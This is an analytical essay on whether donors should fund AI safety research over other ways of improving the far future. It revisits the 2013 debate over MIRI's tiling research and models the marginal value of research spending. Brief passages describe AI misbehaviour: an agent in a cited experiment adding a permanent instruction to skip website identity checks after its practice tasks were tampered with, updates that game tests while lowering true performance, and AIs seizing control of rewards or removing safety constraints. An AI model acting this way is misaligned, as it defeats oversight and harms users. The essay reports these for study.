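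Their more general objection applies even if the best use is that much better. Different groups may divide up space, and the distances between stars may make each territory easy to defend. If a third of the resources go to people who use them ideally and the rest go to waste, the future is worth a third of the maximum, which fits neither category on Bostrom's two-part scale. Slightly increasing the share that is used ideally would slightly improve the future. Uncertainty has a similar effect, because averaging a two-peaked forecast with a smooth one usually fills in the gap between the peaks.

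MacAskill and Assadi think advanced AI could make some arrangements permanent even without a catastrophe, though a defender of maxipok could argue that only a catastrophe has permanent effects. An AI system assigned to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups and check its goals against them, but nobody has built such a system. MacAskill and Assadi think some lasting lock-in of values, institutions or power this century is at least as likely as extinction. One commenter on their summary, *Against Maxipok*, argued that even an AI with fixed goals would keep learning, and that new evidence could change what the concepts in those goals mean.

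Other commenters there defended maxipok more directly. One objected that Bostrom had offered it as a rule of thumb, which a single counterexample cannot refute, and that the authors had not argued that their alternatives would do more good in expectation than maxipok. The same person found a weaker version of Dichotomy plausible, in which most lock-ins that predictably lead away from the best outcomes destroy more than 90% of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes. Another thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

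Given these replies, the world-government example proves only that following maxipok is sometimes a mistake. A donor needs to know how often, which depends on what the alternatives can achieve.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that other ways of improving the far future could achieve a great deal. He estimates the future's expected value by multiplying two numbers. "Surviving" is the chance of avoiding a nearly worthless future this century, and "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if humanity does so, as a share of the best it could feasibly achieve. His illustrative figures are 80% and 10%, which give an expected value of 8%. Removing all the risk would raise this to 10%, a gain of two points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. If Surviving were 99% and Flourishing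 1%, the second gain would be 9,801 times the first.

The argument is weaker for people who are more pessimistic about survival. The two problems are equally large when Surviving and Flourishing are equal. So if surviving futures are worth 10% of the best one, someone who puts existential risk above 90% should consider survival the bigger problem.

Even for an optimist, the factor of 36 compares the gains from solving each problem completely, or from removing the same share of each shortfall, and a dollar might do neither. Because the model multiplies the two numbers, raising either by 1% of its current value is equally good. A low figure for Flourishing therefore strengthens the case for working on it only if a poor future is easier to improve by a given percentage, which is a claim about tractability.

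Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the essays by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, gives rough guesses of how work on Flourishing compares with work on Surviving. They put the scale of the Flourishing problem at about 100 times that of Surviving, and think it is 10 to 100 times more neglected but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the last two factors roughly cancel. Multiplying the ranges would make work on Flourishing between 10 and 1,000 times as good, yet they conclude only that it is at least "in the same ballpark". MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view. Their caution is sensible, because the whole advantage could disappear if they have overestimated tractability by a factor of a thousand.

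MacAskill and Trammell's case for neglectedness starts from what people will pay to stay alive. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. They now spend far less than that on reducing existential risk, but warnings could lead them to spend more. There is no similar demand for using distant galaxies wisely. MacAskill and Trammell admit that this lack of demand may also make progress harder, since it is easier to alert people to a danger they already fear than to make them care about something new.

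They also argue that work on survival does less good than it seems to, because the worlds that need saving are probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a Flourishing of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a Flourishing of 1%. If a donor learns that a project has averted a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. The expected value of the rescued future is then 1.9% of the best feasible one, compared with an average of 10% across both worlds. On these invented numbers, preventing catastrophe is only about a fifth as valuable as it first appeared. The true correlation between high risk and low Flourishing could be much weaker, and they give one reason it might be reversed. If computers can yield far more capability than people expect, AI takeover is more likely, but a future that avoids it could also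 be far better.

David Manheim (2025), in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argued that improving surviving futures is much harder than preventing catastrophe. The likely sources of existential risk are well known, and there are some clear ways to reduce them, at the least by not causing them. By contrast, nobody has a record of steering complex civilisations over thousands of years, and he thought most attempts would help in some plausible futures and do harm in others. In the comments, Tyler John replied that powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals would make the far future predictable. Manheim answered that building such agents is the aim of AI alignment, which most people would class as preventing existential risk. His answer doesn't refute John's point, but it suggests that AI safety research may be the best way to make the future steerable.

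### What a rival to AI safety research would have to achieve

MacAskill lists concrete projects in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), but warns that he has not vetted them deeply and that many may prove useless or harmful. One is to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, for instance by requiring AI systems to refuse to help with coups and by having armed forces buy from several suppliers. Another is to include a clause in new space laws making any claim to resources beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He also suggests giving major new institutions an expiry date, so that later generations must renew them. Intelsat, the multilateral project behind the first global satellite network, began under interim agreements that were replaced by permanent ones nine years later.

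A donor can work out how much such projects would have to achieve to match AI safety research. The forum user who was comfortable paying $100 million to remove 0.01% of existential risk in effect required $1 million of AI safety research to remove a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. With MacAskill's figures of 80% and 10%, a rival project that costs $1 million matches this if it improves the surviving future by 1.25 millionths of its current expected value. The table applies this standard to three projects, using invented assumptions about what is at stake.

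| Rival | Assumed stakes | What $1 million must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI-enabled dictatorship | A permanent dictatorship would halve the value of the surviving future | Lower the chance of one by 2.5 in a million |
| Space governance | Some groups would use resources ideally and others would waste them | Move one part in 8 million of all resources to the better users |
| Widening moral concern | It could turn the worst possible future into the best, and the worst is as bad as the best is good | Shift a chance of 1 in 16 million from the worst to the best |

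The targets look easier further down the table only because the assumed stakes rise. There is no evidence that a million dollars would achieve any of them, or that it would buy the one-in-a-million reduction in risk. The dictatorship row is the easiest to compare with AI safety research, since a coup could happen within years and people can test whether an AI system would help with one. A treaty clause, by contrast, would have to survive for centuries and bind whoever holds power by then.

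MacAskill and Assadi propose that altruists look for "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. At the forum user's price, getting such a decision entirely right would be worth at least as much as spending $800 million on risk reduction. To match what a million dollars would achieve through risk reduction, a donor would need to contribute at most 1/800 of that success, but would have to know which decision was right.

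### Widening moral concern

In 2018, Jacy Reese, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, argued for preferring moral circle expansion to AI alignment. The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests people take seriously, and expanding it means including those they now neglect, such as farmed animals and perhaps sentient computer programs. Reese feared that powerful beings in the far future would use huge numbers of weaker minds for labour, experiments or entertainment, and ignore their suffering. For example, a program that runs an asteroid mine might be able to suffer but have no face or voice to make anyone pity it.

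Reese therefore put the expected value of the far future close to zero. This changes the comparison, because preventing extinction is worth little if the future it preserves is worth little, and does harm if that future is worse than nothing. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours had argued that survival at least leaves the decision to wiser descendants. Reese replied that those descendants could also choose badly, so the argument assumes the optimism it is meant to support.

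Reese counted one organisation in effective altruism explicitly devoted to expanding the moral circle, the Sentience Institute, and many devoted to alignment. The gap depends on what counts as expanding the moral circle, though. The leading farmed-animal charities had combined budgets of about $7.5 million in 2016, slightly more than the $6.6 million estimated for alignment. Reese also expected this work to stay neglected, because people have a selfish interest in AI that obeys them but not in the welfare of minds unlike their own.

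Reese thought technical research is generally easier than social change, and called this the strongest argument for alignment. Moral progress might also reverse, while a solution to alignment might need to work only once. Reese acknowledged that most of the disagreement rests on intuition. The case for expanding the moral circle is strongest for someone who already doubts that the future will be good. Others can accept that the moral circle matters and still see little reason to think today's campaigns will affect minds that may not exist for centuries.

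Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, considers spreading good values as a way to improve the future without doing much to secure it. This seems to him to have less leverage than work that both improves and secures the future.

### Where AI safety research falls

AI safety research can both prevent extinction and improve the futures where humanity survives. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) compared these two goals, and one contributor noted that most AI safety work serves the second if "extinction" means the end of all intelligent life from Earth. An AI that killed every human could still build its own civilisation. Beckstead had already recommended thinking of AI in terms of long-term path dependence or lock-in. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Michelle Hutchinson (2026) finds that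 people who prioritise the far future now pay more attention to AI dangers other than extinction.

The definitions in the Surviving and Flourishing model make the boundary even less stable. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as nearly worthless only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, where 100% is the best feasible future. If a rogue AI created a world worth 1% of the best one, humanity would have "survived" in their sense even if every human were dead. Preventing that takeover would then count as work on Flourishing rather than Surviving, although the research and its benefits would be the same.

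A donor can fund AI safety work that aims to improve the future if humanity survives. MacAskill recommends more work on which goals to give AI systems, so that even an AI that escaped human control would produce something good. Research on how to make an AI follow any given goal mainly helps humanity survive, while the choice of goal mainly affects how good the future is after that. One critic of the debate week thought few real projects fit clearly into one category or the other, and doubted that settling the question would change much.

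## What was the 2013 case for and against funding Friendly AI research?

Muehlhauser expected superintelligent machines to determine both whether humanity survives and whether it flourishes, so his case for Friendly AI research did not need to distinguish the two. In his June 2013 post for MIRI, he compared humanity's position to sending a probe to colonise distant solar systems before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. Events on Earth can affect those systems only by changing what goes into the probe. On this view, better schools or wiser institutions matter to the far future only if they change the values that end up in the machines. He thought superintelligence was probably inevitable unless a global catastrophe stopped scientific progress first.

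### The argument in five steps

In a footnote, Muehlhauser gave a more formal version that Beckstead had suggested to him, without necessarily endorsing it:

1. To a first approximation, only the future of humanity matters.
2. That future depends far more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else.
3. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop in a better way.
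4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do that.
5. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

Muehlhauser pointed to Beckstead's dissertation for step 1 and to a book that Bostrom was writing for step 2. He thought step 4 was the most dubious and least explored part of the argument. His list of rivals explains the doubt, since all of them might help machine intelligence develop well. The presumption in step 3 would then favor them too, leaving step 4 as the only reason to rank Friendly AI research above them.

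The post contains little to support that ranking. The closest it comes is Muehlhauser's fear that the world's elites would not take the problem seriously until AI was only a few decades away, when it would be especially hard to develop the mathematics in time. He feared that humanity would then have to gamble its survival on AIs it had little reason to trust. This is a reason to start early, but it doesn't show that donors should fund mathematics first.

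### A pass-or-fail test

Yudkowsky made a separate case in reply to Beckstead's article on trajectory changes. He saw the future as a pass-or-fail test. Humanity passes if somebody builds a stable, self-improving AI that works out what is good by a sound procedure, instead of following a list of values its designers wrote. This must happen before some event makes it permanently impossible. He thought the most likely such event was a self-improving AI with the wrong goals, though a nanotechnology war could also be one. In his view, people who considered Friendly AI easy, or trusted its builders to be extremely competent, should work on preventing such a war. But he thought humanity was far behind on Friendly AI research.

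Even if he was right about the test, a donor could help humanity pass it in several ways, such as gaining more time or finding better people to work on it. Beckstead answered that he had not tried to evaluate Friendly AI as a cause. To do that, he would need to know how well humanity would respond to AI risk without extra help, how much more effort would improve the response, how much work was already under way, and what the best alternatives were. Viewing the problem as a pass-or-fail test does not answer these questions about marginal returns and counterfactual impact.

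### The Tiling Agents paper

In June 2013, a draft paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, appeared on LessWrong for comment. It gave MIRI's supporters a concrete example of Friendly AI research. The paper modelled an AI that builds a successor, or rewrites itself, only if it can prove that the result will serve its goals. Such agents "tile" when each one approves another very like itself, so that the design and its goals repeat like tiles on a floor.

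An AI that relies on a consistent system of logic can't prove that a successor using the same system reasons correctly, because it would also be proving that its own reasoning is correct. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Löb showed that if a system can prove that a statement is true if the system can prove it, then the system can prove the statement itself. A system that could prove that everything it proves is true could therefore prove any statement, including false ones, and so would not be consistent.

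The paper offered partial ways around this. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), an early response from outside MIRI, describes two constructions in which each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, without their powers of reasoning ever falling below a set level. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not find a satisfactory version for agents that reason with probabilities or for agents with limited computing power, and any real AI would be both.

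Yudkowsky was interested in proofs because small risks add up. He imagined an AI that rewrites itself a billion times. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 63%. To keep the total below 1%, the risk per rewrite would have to be about one in a hundred billion, and it is hard to see how testing could establish that. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so a long chain of proofs from true axioms doesn't accumulate errors this way.

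He admitted that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work, but defended it with a comparison to chess. He argued that explaining how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is still a long way from building a good chess computer, but that anyone who can't explain it doesn't understand the problem well enough to start.

### Sinick's challenge

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who had previously worked at GiveWell, was not persuaded and asked in the comments why the paper's model was more relevant to safe AI than others he could make up. For example, he said, one could model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its strategy according to which choices win more games. He granted that research on how to stop China's output from falling might conceivably help somebody build a safe AI, but he would still bet heavily that three other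 approaches would reduce AI risk more cheaply: raising rationality, spreading concern for global welfare, and building the human capital of people who already have that concern.

His main reason was that, as far as anyone could tell, the paper's model might be only one of 10^10 that were about equally likely to resemble the first advanced AI.

Taken literally, this figure would defeat the case for funding the research. Suppose, generously, that a million dollars would completely solve the safety problem for one model, and that this would remove a 10% risk of catastrophe if the model turned out to be right. Since the model has a 10^-10 chance of being right, the expected reduction in risk is 10^-11. At the forum user's price for reducing existential risk, the same money should buy a reduction of 10^-6, which is 100,000 times as much. The research would match that price only if its solution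 worked for about 100,000 of the ten billion models. Its value therefore depends heavily on how far a result about one kind of AI applies to others.

Sinick added that donors could wait until the shape of advanced AI became clearer, when safety research could focus on the actual systems. He compared AI to the first bridges, whose designers could choose from trillions of combinations of materials and features. When they discovered that a material was too weak, they could rule out every design that used it. He expected AI to develop through similar experiments, and thought there was a fairly high chance that the world's elites would handle its arrival well. In the meantime, he thought the best use of effort was to get good people into positions of future influence. He believed MIRI's research had positive expected value, but not enough to compete with the best alternatives.

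### Do ideas carry over?

Yudkowsky replied that, because every new computer program is unique, the same argument would wrongly imply that sixty years of AI research had produced no useful ideas. In his view, researchers collect ideas that apply to many programs, rather than trying to guess one password out of ten billion, where every wrong guess is worthless. He would even have welcomed a paper about economies if it showed how one economy could build another while deriving all its prices from the same fixed set of basic values.

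He also thought that research on a hard question has to begin with a precise problem, even an unrealistic one. His example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power. Because AIXI was precisely defined, critics could state exactly what was wrong with it, including that it would try to seize control of its own rewards. Yudkowsky said he would consider the tiling paper worthwhile if somebody responded with a list of five key properties its design lacked.

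This is a reasonable account of how research begins but a weaker argument for donating. A paper can clarify a problem and still help too little, or too late, to be a better use of money than the donor's other options.

Sinick had considered another defence, that the stakes are so high that even a tiny chance of relevance is enough. Yudkowsky wrote that he "vehemently" rejected multiplying tiny probabilities by large payoffs in real life, the kind of reasoning behind the puzzle known as Pascal's mugging. The defence would have failed anyway, because Sinick's alternatives were also meant to protect the far future, so V cancels out of the comparison. Without that defence, Yudkowsky needed the research to have a substantial chance of being relevant, and he never gave a figure for that chance.

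Sinick guessed that the first advanced AI would resemble a human mind, with many interacting specialised parts and no mathematically defined utility function. Yudkowsky answered that some of the first flying machines had feathers and beaks, and that he would like to tell Sinick to read the standard AI textbook. They did not resolve their disagreement, but by the end they agreed on what it was. Sinick thought that AI in general had not made enough progress for anyone to have a research programme with a reasonable chance of success, and said he would have to re-evaluate his position entirely if that was wrong.

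### Who has to explain what?

Beckstead was sceptical for a different reason. Evolution had produced humans, who reason about their own reasoning without getting stuck on Löb's theorem. He therefore expected that AI builders would either never need a solution or find one in the ordinary course of their work. He asked for a concrete case in which the problem would cause trouble, and got the example of an AI that accepts $10 to destroy itself because it can't prove that its future decisions will be better than nothing. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, had described the same difficulty and thought it came from basing decisions only on proofs.

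Beckstead wanted MIRI to explain what each technical question was, why an answer would help machine intelligence benefit humanity, and why whoever built advanced AI would not find the answer anyway. Muehlhauser agreed that MIRI had a lot to explain and had barely begun on the last two points. But he thought the same was true of everyone who wanted to affect the far future, and that someone who donated to the Against Malaria Foundation for that reason had roughly as much to explain as MIRI, if not more.

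Beckstead pointed out that a malaria charity doesn't claim to improve the far future, so it is fair to expect more from MIRI. Muehlhauser accepted this, but replied that a donor choosing between projects for the sake of the far future should hold them all to the same standard. He was right, and the point applies equally to Sinick, who never estimated how much rationality training or human capital would lower the risk. But if none of the options has a good estimate, that is no reason to prefer Friendly AI research, so step 4 still lacked a supporting argument.

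### The view from machine learning

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, thought most of MIRI's picture of advanced AI was reasonable. He objected to MIRI treating self-modification as special, since any program that learns is modifying itself. He doubted that an AI could prove its modifications safe, or that it would need to. He also expected researchers to solve most of the problems MIRI was studying as a side effect of more fundamental work, because any advanced AI would require solving them.

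Steinhardt suggested that statistics could also provide long-lasting guarantees, through a tool called a martingale. Another commenter illustrated the idea with a civilisation that controls some share of the universe's resources and perishes if its share ever falls to zero. If it starts with 90% of the resources and always acts so that its expected share in the next period is at least its present share, it has at least a 90% chance of surviving for ever, even though every step carries some risk. The commenter worried that this only restated the problem, since it left open how to build an AI that behaves this way. Yudkowsky asked where the statistical guarantees would come from, because test results may stop applying when circumstances change.

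Despite his doubts, Steinhardt thought it was reasonable for MIRI to continue, because he was not highly confident in his own intuitions and believed a field makes progress when researchers with different intuitions pursue different programmes. A commenter who had attended one of MIRI's workshops on the problem was happy for people to work on anything that seemed relatively plausible, because he thought scientific fields that tolerate such work tend to be healthier.

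This is a good reason for a field to have some people working on tiling, but it gives a donor little help in deciding whether the next dollar should go to them. Steinhardt said he was not claiming that MIRI's research was the most important thing anyone could do, and he didn't think MIRI believed that either.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, doubted that anyone could yet know what would help. Muehlhauser asked him why, and found that it was because he thought advanced AI was probably centuries away. Aaronson said his view of the most pressing tasks would almost certainly change if he gave any significant weight to AI arriving within a few decades.

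### What advanced AI turned out to be

Today's most capable AI systems are large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. They do not decide what to do by proving theorems about their successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as examples of models that have become better at coding, using tools and carrying out multi-step tasks.

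Sinick was therefore right that the paper studied a kind of machine that people were unlikely to build, but his reasons look weaker. The ten billion models were never equally likely, since neural networks were already an active field in 2013, and he doubted that neural networks or any other existing programme would lead to advanced AI. Yudkowsky's guess was worse, because he could imagine someone expecting Friendly AI to have almost nothing in common with decision theory only if they had learned about AI from popular books praising "the wonderful chaos of neural networks".

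Muehlhauser was closer than Aaronson on timing. Aaronson had centuries in mind, but systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work arrived in little more than a decade. That makes Sinick's advice to wait look riskier than it did in 2013. But he was roughly right that waiting would let researchers experiment on the kind of AI they are worried about, as they now can.

One of the most accurate forecasts came from a defender of MIRI's work in a debate with Beckstead. He thought people might build powerful AI without a good framework for understanding its behaviour, just as people who had never heard of proofs or probabilities might still have built neural networks by trial and error. Something like what he predicted happened, which weakens Beckstead's hope that ordinary development would produce whatever theory was needed. It doesn't show that tiling was the theory AI builders lacked.

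### Self-modification became a real problem

The question behind the tiling paper has become practical now that some AI agents can rewrite parts of themselves. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with a system in which one AI agent improves another and can also change how it makes improvements. When the experimenters tampered with the system's practice tasks, the agent added a permanent instruction to skip a check on the identity of websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on tasks that had not been tampered with.

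Builders of self-improving systems have mostly followed Steinhardt's instincts about proof. They test each new version and keep the ones that score well (*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, 2026). Yudkowsky had warned that testing is unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, and some recent theory supports him. Moser, Frolov and colleagues prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) that no automated check can approve every improvement and reject everything else. Their proof imagines an update that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if approved and well if rejected, so either verdict is wrong.

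Limiting the tests makes the task possible only if the developer is satisfied with improvement on the tests. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the test score but lower true performance.

Their theorem is evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that mathematical ideas carry over between architectures, since it applies to language-model agents as well as to any other sufficiently general program. But the proof relies on classical results about computation that were decades old in 2013 and would have been possible without MIRI's work, so it isn't evidence that the tiling paper was a good investment.

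*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies self-modification using learning theory, the mathematics of when a program's success on known examples will extend to new ones. It concludes that good test results are not enough if an agent can keep expanding the range of systems it might become without a matching increase in data.

### What became of tiling

Abram Demski, who has continued the research, wrote in late 2024 that he knew of nobody else from the earlier group who was still working on it. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he calls tiling perhaps the best-motivated approach to theoretical AI safety. If an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are effectively in a fight with it, so they should want constraints that it would not choose to remove. But he describes the results so far as very theoretical. He has also lost interest in the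 approach based on Löb's theorem, because results about probabilities can be strong enough and rely on less dubious solutions.

One commenter there questioned whether AI safety needs a theory of full self-modification. The commenter suggested that it might be easier to study systems whose basic learning method stays fixed while everything built on top of it changes, and thought deep learning was clearly not fully self-improving AI. Demski replied that a learning system can contain inner agents with their own opinions about self-improvement, and that nobody knows how to rule this out.

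Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They note that Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which largely supports Wei Dai's suspicion. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses a complete plan for every possible situation at once. If the agent's rewards depend only on what it does, and not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could do equally well by planning to act as the modified version would.

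Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because an agent that has made all its decisions in advance has no need to trust its later self. A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time and may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it will receive $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red one twice, and nothing for a mixture. It may press red because it expects to press red on the other occasion. They can prove that such an agent tiles if they assume that such failures don't happen, but they call this assumption unjustifiable. They say that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they offer significant practical advice.

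The paper's other descendants are mostly theoretical as well:

- *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats tiling as part of a wider problem of delegation, which also includes how humans can build an AI that they can trust to help them.
- *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offers two that avoid the obstacle.
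- *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a self-improving system cannot fully certify its successor, and asks only for approximate trust over a limited period.

Löb's theorem has been more helpful in a neighbouring field, the study of programs that can read each other's code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), a program cooperates if it can find a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When it meets a copy of itself, a version of the theorem guarantees that both will find the proof if they can search long enough. This result does not depend on solving the tiling problem, though.

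A small revival is possible. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, posted in June 2026, considers language models that keep learning after release. It suggests that theorists could work on whether such a model's values will stay stable, and names MIRI's tiling research as a place to start, though MIRI itself has moved on to policy. The suggestion takes up two sentences in a long list of mostly experimental projects.

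More than a decade later, the tiling results have given researchers a clearer vocabulary and some further mathematics. They have not produced the usable safety method that a donor might have hoped for, and they have had no evident effect on how companies make AI systems safe.

### The people the research attracted

Some of MIRI's supporters expected a different benefit. One argued in the 2013 discussion that precise technical problems would attract thinkers whom nothing else could, and that these thinkers might later work on strategic questions. Another hoped that good mathematics would give people concerned about AI safety more credibility. The first comment under the draft shows that this could work. The commenter had suspected MIRI of spending its money on popular science books and Harry Potter fan fiction, and was impressed to see it publish technical research.

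The defender who hoped for credibility also thought that faster AI progress was probably bad for society, so even safety-minded theoretical work might do net harm, leaving aside its effect on reputation. With that effect included, he thought the case for the work was relatively clear, but he admitted that his reasoning might be self-serving.

Paul Christiano is the most striking example of someone involved early. He helped refine the tiling research at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, and later worked with Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein on a way to represent agents with beliefs about themselves. He went on to help pioneer training AI systems on human feedback. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* credits that method with making language models safe and steerable enough for the general public, but says it probably also sped up progress towards dangerous capabilities.

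The tiling paper should not get all the credit for this. Christiano was at the workshop before the paper existed, so he was already interested, and he might have done the same later work without MIRI. To measure the counterfactual impact, a donor would need to know how many researchers would otherwise have spent their careers on something unrelated to AI safety.

If attracting people was the main benefit, the research also has to be compared with cheaper or more direct ways of attracting them. Sinick had already recommended building human capital. MIRI's best answer is that talented mathematicians will come for a real problem but not for a recruitment campaign. That may well be true of some of them, but it defends the tiling paper as field-building, which is a different argument from Muehlhauser's five steps.

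## How can the value of one more dollar of research be estimated?

Nobody in the 2013 argument over Friendly AI estimated how much risk a dollar of research would remove, and donors today have little more to go on. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone publishes such estimates for individual charities. Michael Dickens, who knew of only a few rough ones from 2021, replied that nobody could produce them with anything close to GiveWell's rigour. He said cruder estimates would need made-up inputs, and changing those would radically change the results, but he still thought more people should try. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, added that such estimates go out of date quickly. GiveWell can rely on slow studies, including one that she thought took eight years to publish, but whole areas of AI safety research can become popular and fall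 out of favour in less time.

Without measurements, a donor has to use a model.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually begin by splitting the value of a dollar into three factors. Importance is the good done by solving 1% of a problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases the resources. When the three are multiplied, the percentages cancel:

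(good ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ dollar) = good ÷ dollar

Suppose that solving the whole AI safety problem would remove a 10% risk of catastrophe, so each 1% solved lowers the risk by one in a thousand. Suppose also that 1% more resources would solve 0.1% of the problem, and that the world has spent $1 billion so far. Another million dollars would add 0.1% to those resources, solving 0.01% of the problem and lowering the risk by one in 100,000.

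*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* correctly calls the product of importance, tractability and neglectedness assumption-free, since it only rewrites good per dollar in a longer form. Assumptions enter when the three factors are given values. If importance and tractability stay constant as money comes in, for example, every doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress, which means that returns are logarithmic. Neglectedness is the easiest factor to look up, and tractability is the hardest because nobody knows how much work a problem like this one needs.

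### Problems of unknown difficulty

In 2014 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a model for this situation. His examples of problems it suits included building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture in number theory, and writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, meaning the total spending needed to solve it completely, and that spending less than this achieves nothing.

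Cotton-Barratt spreads the probability of success over a wide range of total spending, using a log-uniform distribution, which gives each doubling of the total the same chance of success. A single best guess at the spending needed would be useless to a donor. If the guess was $50 billion and the world had spent $3 billion, the next million would seem worthless.

Take a problem that might need anything from y = $10 million to z = $1 trillion. The range contains five factors of ten, so there is a 20% chance that the difficulty lies between $10 million and $100 million, a 20% chance that it lies between $100 million and $1 billion, and so on. The chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches X is

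ln(X ÷ y) ÷ ln(z ÷ y)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that one more dollar solves the problem is the slope of that curve:

1 ÷ (X × ln(z ÷ y))

Here ln(z ÷ y) is about 11.5. When the world has already spent $100 million, another $1 million buys about a 9 in 10,000 chance of success. When it has spent $10 billion, another $1 million buys about a 9 in 1,000,000 chance. A hundredfold increase in spending therefore cuts the value of the next dollar by a factor of 100.

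Those are the odds before anyone starts work. If researchers have spent X dollars without success, the difficulty must be greater than X, and the remaining possibilities become more likely. The formula is then 1 ÷ (X × ln(z ÷ X)). The table gives both versions as chances in a million that the next $1 million solves the problem.

| Spent so far | As judged at the start | Given no solution yet |
|---|---|---|
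| $100 million | 870 | 1,090 |
| $1 billion | 87 | 145 |
| $3 billion | 29 | 57 |
| $10 billion | 9 | 22 |

The guess about the upper limit has a limited effect on the results because the formula takes its logarithm. Raising the limit from $1 trillion to $10 trillion would change the 22 in the bottom row to 14. Cotton-Barratt also considered a distribution with no upper limit, and there too the chance falls in proportion to 1 ÷ X. The model's main conclusion, that a dollar is worth about a tenth as much once ten times as much has been spent, is therefore more robust than any particular entry in the table.

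### From a solution to a lower risk

A solution prevents a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would otherwise have happened, the people building AI use the solution, and it would not have been found anyway. A donor has to multiply by the chance of each. With invented values of 10%, 50% and 20%, the product is 1%. The next $1 million then lowers existential risk by about 11 in a million if the world has already spent $100 million, but by 0.2 in a million if it has spent $10 billion. The forum user's figure, a reduction of one in a million for $1 million, lies between the two.

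The chance that the solution would have come anyway needs the most care. In a follow-up article, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that if a problem is soluble, somebody will probably solve it eventually, so extra money mainly brings the date forward. For fusion, he guessed that the world spends $5 billion a year, that a solution would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time spending reaches 100 times the total so far. His formula then gives

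0.5 × $1,000 billion ÷ ($5 billion × ln(100)) = about $22

of benefit for each dollar spent. Most of that comes from having cheap energy slightly sooner.

Existential risk from AI does not work like this. A safety method that arrives a year before dangerous AI may be worth little more than one that arrives a month before, and one that arrives a month after may be worth nothing. Cotton-Barratt's model can be adapted to a deadline of this kind. Call the total that the world will have spent by the deadline S. If other funders do not react, a dollar given at any time before then raises the total from S to S + 1, and it makes the difference only if the problem needed exactly that last dollar. The chance of this is

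1 ÷ (S × ln(z ÷ X))

This is the earlier formula with S in place of the first X, which accounts for the chance that the solution would have come anyway. A donor therefore has to forecast how much everyone else will spend before the deadline. A field that looks neglected today may offer poor returns if others will spend billions on it before then.

### Where the model breaks down

Cotton-Barratt meant the model for problems whose difficulty people don't know even to within an order of magnitude. As a test of this, he suggested that no range from some figure to ten times that figure should have more than a 30% chance of containing the answer. The example passes at the start, when each factor of ten has a 20% chance. It fails once spending passes about $460 million, and by $3 billion only two and a half factors of ten remain, each with a 40% chance. The donor has become more confident only because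 the model assumes that $1 trillion must be enough.

Some problems cannot be solved however much is spent. If there was a 50% chance from the start that this problem was one of them, every dollar spent without success makes that more likely. After $10 billion has been spent without success, the next $1 million has about a 6 in a million chance of solving the problem, compared with 22 in a million in the table.

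Thresholds also complicate the estimate. A task may combine a puzzle of unknown difficulty with routine work of known cost. If every safety method needed $1 billion of tests on very large models, research could not succeed with less than $1 billion in total spending. Other tasks can be finished by a slow but certain method, so the distribution of possible total costs has a spike at the cost of that method.

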